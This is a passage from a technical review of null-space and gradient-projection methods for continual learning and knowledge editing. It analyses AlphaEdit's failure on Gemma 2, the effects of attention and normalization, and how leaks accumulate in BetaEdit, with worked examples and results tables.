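Ru and colleagues make two compromises. The first is to keep only the sum of the columns of $J^l$, because the matrix has one column per pixel and decomposing it takes a lot of computation. That sum describes the response to brightening every pixel by the same amount. If a unit's input rises with one pixel and falls equally with another, the effects cancel and the sum is zero. They call this a weak guarantee. The second compromise concerns the first layer, where $J^1$ is the identity matrix and the slope condition would allow no update. Freezing this layer seriously impaired learning, so they gave each task its own first layer. The network then needs a task label for each image, and an edited language model has no such label for its prompts.

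The experiments trained networks on ten tasks in sequence, with a defense that penalizes steep slopes. The following figures are average accuracies over all tasks under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks in the study:

| Benchmark | Gradient projection memory | DGP |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 34.4% | 36.6% |

On the two versions of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher with DGP (97.6% and 98.1%, against 97.2% and 97.1%). The clean results for Split-CIFAR100 are hard to interpret. The results table lists DGP at 48.0% on clean images and 67.2% under a weak attack, which suggests that the columns were swapped. But Ru and colleagues write that DGP did slightly worse than gradient projection memory on clean images, which is true only if the columns are in the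 right order.

Both methods protected the same share of the layer inputs' energy on these benchmarks, so the gains probably come from the additional slope directions. These directions may help by preserving slopes, but they also leave less room for updates, which could reduce ordinary forgetting. A control run with the same number of extra directions taken from the layer inputs would separate the two effects.

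Each task now requires two decompositions per layer. If a layer's memory fills up, DGP discards its weakest directions to make room, which reduces protection somewhat. The attacks were milder than is usual in this field. At the usual strength, every method, including DGP, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

DGP would not have prevented the failure in the ReLU example, because protecting the slope at a point doesn't protect the neighborhood around it. At $(1, 0)$, the silent unit's value and slope are both zero, so DGP leaves its direction unconstrained and the weight can still rise by 20.

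The full slope condition would also leave almost no room for edits in a language model. In Llama 3 8B, the derivative of a key with respect to the MLP's 4,096-dimensional input can span up to 4,096 directions, so four stored vectors could use up all 14,336 input dimensions of the down-projection. A practical version would have to protect only the directions in which prompts vary, for example by recording several paraphrases of each prompt.

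### Later approaches to shifted inputs

In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) replace slope protection with bounds that cover a whole region around each image, objecting that DGP must store too much gradient information for large models. Their method surrounds each image with a box containing every image that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and calculates the range of values each layer can produce for that box. Training then penalizes the worst case within the box. A separate network generates the classifier's weights for each task, so this method also needs to know the task.

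Bounds of this kind would detect the silent ReLU unit, because a box of radius 0.1 around $(1, 0)$ contains $(1, 0.1)$. Under AutoAttack, the stronger version of SHIELD reached 63.08% on Split-CIFAR100 and 57.9% on Split-miniImageNet. Krukowski and colleagues list DGP at 36.6% and 32.1% on the same benchmarks, but they copied those figures from the earlier paper and changed parts of the network architecture, so the difference isn't due to the bounds alone.

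Their theorem about preserving robustness during later training has the same problem with value and slope. As printed, it requires only that the outputs at the original image change by at most half the certified margin. But an update can leave those outputs unchanged and still change the outputs elsewhere in the box, as the ReLU example shows. The condition would have to limit the largest change over the whole box.

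In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the weight update from ordinary training on a new task lay along the 0.06% of weight directions to which the old task's loss was most sensitive, far more than if the update's direction were random. They argue that existing projection methods reduce this alignment only on the input side of a layer. Their method, backGP, adds a projector on the output side of each layer, which also keeps updates perpendicular to the old task's gradients with respect to the layer's outputs.

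An output-side constraint has an advantage when inputs shift, because it applies to any input the layer receives. Even if $DPe$ is large, it lies in directions to which the old task's loss is insensitive, at least to first order and near the stored examples. Peng and colleagues report 8.1% less forgetting and 5.9% better final performance when they add backGP to existing methods, but these results do not isolate the effect of input shifts.

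Another option is to make the network respond more smoothly before later updates. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) does this by training with small perturbations. In most of its experiments, robustness improved and ordinary accuracy stayed competitive or rose. Smoothing reduces the original network's sensitivity, but it does not limit the slopes that a later weight update introduces.

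### How normalization spreads a change

Normalization rescales a whole vector, so a change in a free direction also affects the protected ones. Suppose a layer normally receives $(3, 0)$ and divides it by its length, which gives $(1, 0)$. An update to an earlier layer then adds 4 to the second coordinate, so the vector becomes $(3, 4)$ and normalizes to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first coordinate of the output drops by 40%, although the update changed only the second coordinate of the input.

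When a perpendicular change is small, normalization barely shrinks the component along the original vector. A drift of 10% of the vector's length shrinks that component by about 0.5%, whereas a drift as long as the vector shrinks it by 29%. In Wu's measurements, which involved no projector, the drift at the last layer was between 36% and 100% of the original length. If that drift were perpendicular to the original vectors, normalization would shrink the components along them by 6% to 29%.

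The position of the normalization matters as well. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) gives the two common arrangements for an attention block or MLP with input $h$:

$$h + \text{Module}(\text{Norm}(h)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + \text{Norm}(\text{Module}(\text{Norm}(h))).$$

With only the inner normalization, a change in the MLP's output enters the residual stream at full size. It may affect later layers less, because residual vectors tend to grow with depth and normalization then divides the change by a larger number. Sandwich normalization adds an outer normalization that rescales the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream.

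### AlphaEdit on Gemma 2

Gemma 2 uses sandwich normalization, and AlphaEdit failed badly on it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, first repeated the original experiments and obtained similar editing scores, including 99.25% efficacy and 68.96% specificity on Llama 3 8B. They then made 2,000 edits to several newer models. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Measure | Before editing | After editing |
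|---|---|---|
| Counterfact efficacy | 12.80% | 45.25% |
| Counterfact specificity | 86.08% | 55.24% |
| ZsRE accuracy on edited facts | 10.85% | 0.43% |
| ZsRE accuracy on unrelated questions | 12.39% | 0.50% |

On Counterfact, the correct answer for a neighboring subject is the edited fact's old answer, so a specificity of 55.24% means that the edited model preferred the new answer on about 44.8% of the neighboring prompts. It preferred the new answer on nearly the same share of the edited prompts, 45.25%, which is the efficacy score. The model barely distinguished between facts the editor had changed and facts it should have left alone, so the efficacy score does not mean that almost half the edits worked. The ZsRE results also suggest general damage.

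Suresh and Hariharan attribute the failure to the normalization after the MLP. They point out that an update $\Delta$ to the down-projection changes the residual stream by

$$\text{RMSNorm}((W + \Delta)k) - \text{RMSNorm}(Wk),$$

where RMSNorm divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. From this they argue that null-space protection before the normalization may not carry over to the residual stream.

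That argument is wrong for exact protection. If $\Delta k = 0$, the two terms are identical and their difference is zero, whatever function comes after the matrix. Normalization is a fixed operation, and the whole-network proof holds with any number of fixed operations. Normalization can't create a change when there is no leak, but it can change the size of an existing leak, since the same leak matters more when the MLP's original output is small.

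Normalization does, however, interfere with writing the new fact. AlphaEdit calculates the change it wants in the residual stream and solves for a weight update that adds this change to the output of the down-projection. With sandwich normalization, the two are no longer the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that the normalization scales every vector to length 1 and the editor wants to add $(0, 1)$ to the residual stream:

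| Original MLP output | After adding (0, 1) | Contribution before the edit | Contribution after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.995, 0.100) |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.100, 0.995) |

When the original output is large, normalization leaves only a tenth of the desired change. When the original output is small, normalization leaves almost all of the change but removes most of the original contribution. Neither case can produce the desired result, $(1, 1)$, because its length is 1.41, and an update to the down-projection can change the direction of the MLP's contribution but not its normalized length.

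A poor fit could also damage other knowledge indirectly. If an update doesn't close the gap to the target, $R$ stays large and the editor makes larger updates at the following layers, which increase both the leak and the response to shifted inputs. This would explain why unrelated answers also got worse, but it remains a hypothesis because the study doesn't report the sizes of the gaps or the updates.

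Other features of Gemma 2 may also have caused the failure. The gated MLP alone can't explain it, because AlphaEdit worked on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which also have gated MLPs. Fang and colleagues report that it outperformed two older editors on the first generation of Gemma, which lacks the outer normalization. That makes normalization a more plausible cause, but the two generations differ in other ways. Suresh and Hariharan also had to choose new editing layers for Gemma 2 and correct an evaluation error caused by its tokenizer. They leave open whether normalization is the only cause and mention the model's low scores before editing as another possibility.

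Fit and protection can be measured separately on the edited model. The leak $DPx$ on stored inputs shows whether the projector protected them, and the gap remaining after each layer's update shows whether the new fact reached the residual stream. The gap has to include the effect of the outer normalization. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared the sum of the modules' contributions in Gemma 2 with the actual residual stream, and found a median relative error of 0.94 when the contributions were read before that normalization and $8 \times 10^{-8}$ when they were read after it. Layer names in the code don't reliably identify this normalization, because `post_attention_layernorm` refers to the normalization before the MLP in Llama and Qwen but to the one after attention in Gemma 2.

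## Attention, context and generated text

Attention mixes in information from other tokens, so an update can change the vector an attention layer produces for a token even if it has no effect on anything computed from that token alone. This can happen to protected text that appears next to something the edit was meant to change. It can also happen during text generation, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input.

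### How a neighbor changes a protected token

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's vector $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i = W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i = W_Vx_i$. These keys are not the keys of the editing literature. The layer scores every token $j$ that token $i$ can attend to, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

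$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j s_{ij}v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the function that produces the weights is called softmax.

Suppose a protected token attends to itself, with value 1, and to one neighbor, with value 0. Both scores are 0, so the weights are equal. An update then changes only the neighbor:

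| Change at the neighbor | Weight on itself | Weight on the neighbor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value rises from 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Score rises from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.73 |

The protected token's own query, key and value stay the same in every row. The two separate changes, +1.00 and −0.23, add up to 0.77, but the actual change is 1.23 because the larger weight now applies to the larger value.

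If the update protects every token of a stored sequence at every updated layer, the vectors of neighboring tokens can't change either, and the whole-network induction covers attention too. The induction doesn't cover the same sequence in a new context. Suppose a stored sequence is "The Louvre is in Paris" and an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in New York. In a text that mentions the tower first, the tokens of the Louvre sentence attend to the tower's tokens, which now have different vectors. If the Louvre sentence comes first, this effect doesn't reach it, at least in a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

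No projector can prevent this while still allowing the edit, because the edit works by changing the vector at the tower's tokens.

### Protected facts after an edited sentence

How much this matters in practice is clearest from an experiment with older editors. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, made 1,683 single edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and asked about a neighboring subject in two ways. One prompt contained only the question, such as "The Louvre Museum is located in". The other put the edited sentence in front: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The figures give the share of prompts on which the model found the correct answer more probable than the edited one:

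| Editor | GPT-J, question alone | GPT-J, after the edited sentence | Llama 3 8B, question alone | Llama 3 8B, after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.43% | 61.99% | 87.17% | 64.25% |
| ROME | 80.26% | 30.42% | 82.19% | 52.21% |
| MEMIT | 81.42% | 38.00% | 82.52% | 30.55% |
| PMET | 81.49% | 39.79% | 81.10% | 32.12% |

The false sentence lowers even an unedited model's score by about 20 points, so the fair comparison is within each column. A single edit lowered the score by 1 to 6 points when the question stood alone and by 12 to 34 points when the edited sentence came first.

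ROME changes only one MLP matrix, but attention weights also shifted because later layers compute queries and keys from the changed vectors. The increase in attention from the prompt's last token to the edited subject correlated with the increase in the wrong answer's probability (a correlation of 0.55).

To test whether the attention weights were a cause, Wang and colleagues ran the edited GPT-J with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. On the prompts with the edited sentence in front, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54.0% and the probability of the correct answer rose by 28.6%, both relative to the edited model. The value vectors still came from the edited model, so the repair removed the shift in attention but not the changed content. This corresponds to going from 1.73 back to 1.50 in the example above.

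Their remedy acts before the weight update, during the search for the vector that makes the model produce the new answer. It penalizes attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation within a layer) that focus on the edited subject more than any head in that layer did originally. With ROME on GPT-J, the score after the edited sentence rose from 30.42% to 49.35%, while success on reworded prompts fell from 99.58% to 96.36%.

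None of these editors uses a null-space projector, so the figures don't show how large the effect would be with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit also has to write a new value at the subject's token, and its projector doesn't limit how later tokens attend to that token. Counterfact's specificity scores wouldn't reveal the problem, since the prompts for those scores mention a neighboring subject but not the edited one.

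### When the query and key matrices both change

AlphaEdit leaves the attention matrices alone. NSPO trains them along with the MLP, and GuardSpace can attach adapters to them. If the updates are $D_Q$ and $D_K$, the score, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt d$, becomes

$$(q_i + D_Qx_i)^\top(k_j + D_Kx_j) = q_i^\top k_j + (D_Qx_i)^\top k_j + q_i^\top D_Kx_j + (D_Qx_i)^\top D_Kx_j .$$

Testing the new query matrix with the old key matrix reveals the second term on the right, and testing the new key matrix with the old query matrix reveals the third. Neither test reveals the product term at the end.

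The product term can account for the entire change in an attention score. Let $q_i$ and $k_j$ both be $(1,0)$, and let the updates add $(0,1)$ to the query and $(0,2)$ to the key. With either update alone, the score stays at 1. With both, it is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 3$. Without the factor $1/\sqrt d$, the weight on token $j$ rises from 0.50 to 0.88 if the only other token keeps a score of 1.

Exact projection on all stored tokens makes $D_Qx_i$ and $D_Kx_j$ zero for any pair of tokens in a stored sequence, which removes every extra term. This requires projectors on both matrices and a record of every token position. NSPO and GuardSpace meet both requirements, up to their thresholds.

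If token $i$ is in the record but its neighbor $j$ is not, the product term is still zero because $D_Qx_i = 0$. But the term $q_i^\top D_Kx_j$ remains, so the protected token's attention weight on its neighbor can change even though its own query hasn't.

With an approximate null space, the product term is usually the smallest of the three. If each leak is 5% of the length of the vector it changes, each single-matrix term can reach 5% of $\|q_i\|\|k_j\|$ and the product term only 0.25%. But softmax responds to absolute differences between scores, so raising one score by 1 multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. The same percentage leak therefore changes the attention weights more in a head with long queries and keys.

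Here too, projection rules out some harmless updates, such as one that adds the same number to all of a token's attention scores and so leaves its attention weights unchanged.

### Conditions for trained prompt tokens

Some methods leave all the weights unchanged and train extra tokens instead. The usual requirement, $DK_0 = 0$, then does not directly apply, because there is no weight update $D$. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out a replacement in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*.

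They start from a frozen image transformer, which splits a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Training adjusts only four added vectors at each of twelve layers. These vectors are called *prompt tokens*, though they are not text. The image tokens attend to them, and the layer then discards the prompt tokens' own outputs. A change in the prompt tokens leaves an old image unaffected only if it does not alter what the image tokens receive through attention.

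With the four prompt tokens as the rows of $P_t$ and their change as $\Delta P$, Lu and colleagues derive three conditions:

- *The scores stay the same:* $Q W_K^\top \Delta P^\top = 0$, where the rows of $Q$ are the queries of the old image tokens. Each image token then gives every prompt token the same weight as before.
- *The weighted sum stays the same:* $S_P\,\Delta P = 0$, where $S_P$ contains the weights that the image tokens give to the prompt tokens. The prompt tokens may change if their weighted changes cancel. For example, if every image token attends equally to two prompt tokens, one can move by $u$ and the other by $-u$.
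- *Normalization stays the same:* the entries of each prompt token keep their mean and standard deviation. Normalization comes before attention, and without this condition its effect on $\Delta P$ isn't linear.

The score condition differs from the one for an ordinary linear layer. PGP, an earlier method, requires $\Delta P$ to be perpendicular to the image tokens. But the model multiplies the image and prompt tokens by the query and key matrices before comparing them, so $\Delta P$ has to be perpendicular to the vectors in $QW_K^\top$.

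Several simplifications separate the conditions from an exact guarantee. The printed conditions omit two factors from normalization, which divides each prompt token by its standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Each omission is harmless in one condition and matters in the other:

- In the score condition, the learned scales matter. The change $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $(1,1)$, but scales of 1 and 2 turn it into $(1,-2)$, whose dot product with $(1,1)$ is $-1$.
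- In the weighted sum, the standard deviations matter. If the two prompt tokens that move by $u$ and $-u$ have standard deviations of 1 and 2, normalization turns the changes into $u$ and $-u/2$. With equal weights of 0.5, they leave $u/4$ instead of cancelling.

A reimplementation can avoid both problems by including the factors in the matrices from which it builds the projectors.

The method also enforces the normalization condition only through a penalty in the training loss, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is not an exact solution. For the other two conditions, they use approximate null spaces. They sort the singular values, find the sharpest bend in the curve, and treat the directions beyond it as free to update. They then mix each projector with the identity matrix, giving the projector a weight $\eta$ between 0.94 and 0.97, to help the model learn new tasks.

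This mixture may relax the constraint much more than those weights suggest. The printed algorithm first divides each projector by its Frobenius norm, which is $\sqrt R$ for $R$ free directions. If 600 of the 768 input directions were free and $\eta$ were 0.97, the update would keep $0.97/\sqrt{600} + 0.03 \approx 0.07$ of its component along a free direction and 0.03 along a protected one. The protected part would therefore shrink by only a little more than half relative to the free part. If the code follows the printed order, the strength of protection depends on the number of free directions as well as on $\eta$.

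The experiments still show large benefits. Each cell gives the final accuracy, with the average loss on earlier tasks in parentheses:

| Benchmark | No projection | PGP | Score condition only | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 87.27% (12.33) | 87.76% (11.98) | 90.58% (6.91) | 91.74% (3.28) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 82.36% (17.36) | 82.71% (16.85) | 88.13% (10.27) | 89.89% (4.91) |
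| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 72.46% (19.41) | 73.12% (18.92) | 78.05% (8.14) | 78.88% (5.06) |
| DomainNet, 10 tasks | 73.28% (25.65) | 73.98% (25.15) | 82.31% (10.89) | 83.54% (8.54) |

PGP reduced forgetting by about half a point, so projecting away from the wrong vectors is almost as bad as not projecting at all. The score condition alone reduced forgetting by 5 to 15 points, and the other two conditions together reduced it by another 2 to 5 points.

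The model has to choose among all the classes it has learned so far, so an old image can lose its correct label simply because a new class scores higher. The remaining loss therefore doesn't measure how much the old images' activations changed.

### The same problem without attention

State-space models carry context without attention. They read a sequence token by token and keep a running summary, the hidden state $h$. For token $x_i$, the layer computes

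$$h_i = \bar A_i h_{i-1} + \bar B_i x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i .$$

The matrix $\bar A_i$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar B_i$ determines what the layer adds to it from the current token, and $C_i$ determines what the layer reads out. In Mamba, a widely used design, all three depend on the current token. The layer computes a step size $\delta_i$ and the matrices $B_i$ and $C_i$ from $x_i$, then combines $\delta_i$ and $B_i$ with a learned matrix $A$ to get $\bar A_i$ and $\bar B_i$.

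Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba-CL*, derive four conditions that keep the layer's output the same on stored sequences. With the stored tokens as the rows of $X$, they are

$$X\,\Delta W^\delta = 0, \qquad \delta\,\Delta A = 0, \qquad \delta X\,\Delta W^B = 0, \qquad X\,\Delta W^C = 0,$$

where $W^\delta$, $W^B$ and $W^C$ are the weights that produce the step size, $B$ and $C$. The conditions on $W^\delta$ and $W^C$ are the familiar ones for a linear layer. In the condition on $W^B$, the step size multiplies each row of $X$ by a positive number, which makes no difference to an exact null space. In an approximate one, it gives more weight to tokens with larger steps.

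If the condition on $A$ applies entry by entry, only $\Delta A = 0$ satisfies it, because Mamba computes the step size with a function whose output is always positive. The method instead updates $A$ through an approximate projector. The projector's printed size, 145 by 145, doesn't match the 2,048 rows of $A$, so anyone reimplementing this part should check the code.

Cheng and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but conservative. The old state's decay rate depends on the product $\delta A$, so doubling the step size $\delta$ and halving $A$ would leave the decay unchanged, but doing so would violate the conditions.

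They fine-tuned a 48-block image model on similar benchmarks. On ImageNet-R with ten tasks, the projections raised final accuracy from 63.72% to 81.67% and cut forgetting from 28.52 to 4.07 points. The projection for the step size contributed most, which makes sense because the step size affects both what the layer keeps and what it writes. The projection for $A$ had little effect. As with the prompt tokens, a slightly relaxed projector gave the best accuracy, although the strict one had the least forgetting.

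Competition between classes can cause forgetting even when the old images' activations don't change. In a control run, Cheng and colleagues froze the whole model and trained only the classifiers for new classes. They still measured 5.44 points of forgetting, more than with Mamba-CL.

Mixed contexts can be unsafe even without attention. If an update changes what one token contributes to the hidden state, that change can affect the computation at every later token, including tokens that the projector protects.

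### When the output becomes the input

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text and reading the extended text to choose the next. Once an updated model chooses a different token than the original model did, its input is no longer a stored sequence, even if the user typed a stored prompt word for word.

An exact guarantee can cover a whole reply only if the stored sequences include that reply. Suppose they contain each prompt followed by the original model's reply, and the model always picks the most probable token. The first token is then the same as before, so the next input is also a stored one, and the same holds for each later token. If only prompts are stored, as with GuardSpace's 520 harmful requests, even an exact guarantee covers only the first token of the reply. The second token depends on the activations at the first reply token, which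 aren't stored.

A small leak can change a token. If the two best candidates have scores of 5.00 and 4.98 before softmax, raising the second by 0.03 reverses the choice. Long replies are more likely to contain such near-ties. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a 500-token reply would have a 39% chance of at least one change. Many changes only swap one suitable word for another, but a different digit in a calculation or a different first word in a refusal can alter everything that follows.

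Efficacy and specificity on Counterfact don't measure this feedback because they compare the probabilities of two given answers. Fang and colleagues also scored generated text for fluency and consistency. Fluency is the entropy of the text's word pairs and triples, which is low if the text repeats itself. Consistency compares the text with reference texts about the new fact. For GPT-J after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, they report a fluency of 618.50 and a consistency of 42.08.

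Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the efficacy and specificity scores but not these two. They obtained 522.45 and 15.44, almost the same as their scores for the unedited model (515.41 and 14.90). This similarity is weak evidence about the edits, because the code that generated text for both models seems to have been faulty. It processed prompts of different lengths together in a way that could misalign the longer ones.

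When Suresh and Hariharan switched to a standard generation function and ran the prompts one at a time, the unedited model's text improved, but the edited model's text was still incoherent. This suggests that editing caused damage the probability-based scores don't detect. The researchers leave the question open, because another fault in the code could also explain the incoherent text. The fluency score alone wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a random string of words also has high entropy.

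Tasks that require a written solution give a clearer signal. *Moir* (2026) compares AlphaEdit projectors built from two sources of stored inputs, WikiText and a set from the paper's own method. On Qwen3, the WikiText projector led to scores near zero on GSM8K math problems and HumanEval programming tasks. With the other projector, both scores stayed close to the unedited model's. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either projector.

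The two tasks that stand out in the results require the model to write out a solution, while the other four benchmarks in the comparison, including MMLU, are multiple choice. That pattern is consistent with errors accumulating during generation, but it could also mean that the WikiText record left out directions that math and code depend on. The recovery with different stored inputs shows at least that the choice of record greatly affects generated answers on some models.

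There appear to be no published measurements of how null-space edits affect multi-turn conversations or prose much longer than a worked solution. The closest evidence is the experiment with the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. If an edited model generates a sentence placing the tower in New York during a conversation, that sentence stays in the context and precedes any later question about the Louvre, as it did in the experiment's prompts.

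## What builds up over many updates

A single update may leak so little that no test detects it. But sequential editing applies hundreds or thousands of updates to the same weights, and each adds a leak. The total depends mainly on whether these leaks point in similar directions.

### How small leaks add

Suppose a layer's output on some stored input has length 1, and each update shifts it by a vector of length $a = 0.01$. If $c$ is the average cosine between the shifts from two different updates, the total shift after $n$ updates is

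$$\sqrt{n a^2 + n(n-1)\,c\,a^2}.$$

For 2,000 updates this gives:

| Average cosine between two leaks | Total shift |
|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 (same direction) | 20 |

Random leaks partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of $n$. If the leaks have a fixed positive average cosine with one another, however small, the total eventually grows in proportion to $n$. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so nobody would notice an average of 0.01 by looking at individual pairs. That average still makes the total more than four times as large as it would be for random leaks.

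The number $n$ counts updates rather than facts. An editor that writes 2,000 facts one at a time makes 2,000 updates to each edited layer, but with batches of 100 it makes 20. Each batch update is usually larger, so it isn't obvious which total will be worse, and results from different batch sizes are hard to compare.

### Why edits tend to align

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive what a long series of edits does to a fact that nobody meant to change. They start from ROME's formula for writing a single fact. If $\delta_i$ is the gap that edit $i$ closes, the output for another key $k_j$ changes after $n$ edits by

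$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i},$$

where $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the keys. The coefficient $p$ is the share of edit $i$ that spills over onto $k_j$. It is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after multiplication by $C^{-1/2}$, which rescales the key space so that every direction has the same energy.

Keys are rarely perpendicular in this sense because a model stores far more facts than a layer has dimensions. Many facts must therefore have directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called *superposition*. Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for all pairs of 128 facts in eleven models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values of $p$ were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped strongly. Facts were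 closer to perpendicular in larger models.

They conclude that interference accumulates linearly and eventually ruins the model. Overlap alone doesn't show this, since the coefficients they measured average about zero. If the coefficients and gaps were unrelated, the terms would partly cancel and the sum would grow only with the square root of $n$. For linear growth, edits whose overlaps have the same sign must also push the output in similar directions.

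Errors from related edits plausibly add up. Suppose a series of edits moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, Notre-Dame to Tokyo and the Panthéon to Cairo, and all three keys overlap with the key for the Louvre. The shifts towards three different cities partly cancel in the output for the Louvre, but all three edits also shift that output away from Paris, and those shifts accumulate.

The same derivation explains why the oldest edits degrade most. Only later edits interfere with a given edit, so the first of 2,000 facts is exposed to interference from 1,999 updates and the last to none.

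### BetaEdit's measurement of the leak

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how far AlphaEdit's leak grows in practice. Their measure is

$$\|(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F,$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of all updates so far and $V_0 = WK_0$ holds the original outputs. An exact projector would keep it at zero for any number of edits. The measure sums over all stored inputs, so a value of 100 with 100,000 inputs means a root-mean-square leak of about 0.3 per input. It also keeps $K_0$ as recorded in the original model, which leaves out upstream drift.

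During 2,000 Counterfact edits to Llama 3 8B, the leak under AlphaEdit was never zero and kept growing. It was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no projector.

This result is less surprising given that AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty on stored inputs with a projector that is nearly the identity at its default threshold. MEMIT penalizes changes in each direction in proportion to the stored inputs' energy there, with a weight of 15,000 in this study. AlphaEdit's remaining penalty has a weight of 10 in every free direction. If the stored-input matrix is a mean, MEMIT's penalty is 150 for a direction with energy 0.01 and 1.5 for one with energy 0.0001. AlphaEdit therefore penalizes changes less than MEMIT does in the free directions with the most energy, which leak most.

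### What history keys contribute

The penalty on history keys helps preserve earlier edits. Liu and colleagues noticed that it also preserves the model's general ability, which has no obvious connection to those edits.

Their explanation is that history keys keep the total weight change small. They compare two versions of a MEMIT-style editor, one with history keys (B) and one without (A), and prove that

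$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^{(B)}\Big\|_F < \Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^{(A)}\Big\|_F$$

for any $T > 1$. The proof assumes that edits do not conflict, meaning that the inner product of any two updates, taken entry by entry, is never negative. Under this assumption, updates that overlap lengthen the sum. The history keys steer each new update away from directions that earlier edits used, which reduces the overlap.

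A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the keys of two edits be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, let each edit have a gap of 1, and put the identity matrix in place of the penalty on stored inputs. The first update is $(0.5, 0)$ in either version. The second then depends on whether the editor remembers the first key:

| | Without history keys | With history keys |
|---|---|---|
| Second update | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.24, 0.36) |
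| Change it causes on the first key | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Change it causes on its own key | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Norm of the two updates together | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The history keys reduce both the interference and the total norm, but the new fact takes hold a little less well.

Without the assumption about conflict, the inequality can reverse. If the second edit has a gap of −1, its update changes sign and partly undoes the first. The total norm is then 0.32 without history keys and 0.44 with them.

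A smaller total norm lowers the bound on the leak but doesn't guarantee a smaller leak, because the update could move into directions with more energy. In the experiments, though, larger norms came with more damage. Without history keys, the norm eventually exploded and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed.

Liu and colleagues also tried three other ways to limit the norm: doubling the penalty on stored inputs, replacing the history keys with keys from randomly chosen edits, and deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three slowed the norm's growth but made editing less successful. The run with random keys is the most useful control because it applies a similar amount of regularization without targeting the facts that need protection.

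### How BetaEdit changes AlphaEdit

BetaEdit restores the penalty that AlphaEdit removed and extends the projector to edited facts. The update at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^\top P_t\Big(\lambda_2 I + \big(K_tK_t^\top + C^{(t)}\big)P_t\Big)^{-1}, \qquad C^{(t)} = \lambda_1 K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} K_iK_i^\top.$$

The matrix $C^{(t)}$ contains the stored inputs and all the history keys. It acts as a penalty inside the inverse, and the projector $P_t$ comes from its eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02. Decomposing the matrix after every edit would take a lot of compute, so BetaEdit refreshes $P_t$ only every 1,000 edits. Until the next refresh, only the penalty protects the facts added since the last one.

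As printed, the threshold applies to the stored inputs' matrix after it has been multiplied by $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 3{,}000$, one of the values in the paper's sensitivity test, a direction would count as free only if the stored inputs' energy along it was below about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. That is 3,000 times stricter than applying a threshold of 0.02 to the unscaled matrix, the setting Liu and colleagues give for AlphaEdit. Part of BetaEdit's advantage could therefore come from a stricter projector rather than from including history keys in it, and anyone reimplementing the method would need to check which matrix the code decomposes.

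Liu and colleagues tested the method by writing facts one at a time, with history keys for MEMIT and AlphaEdit too. Efficacy on Counterfact was:

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
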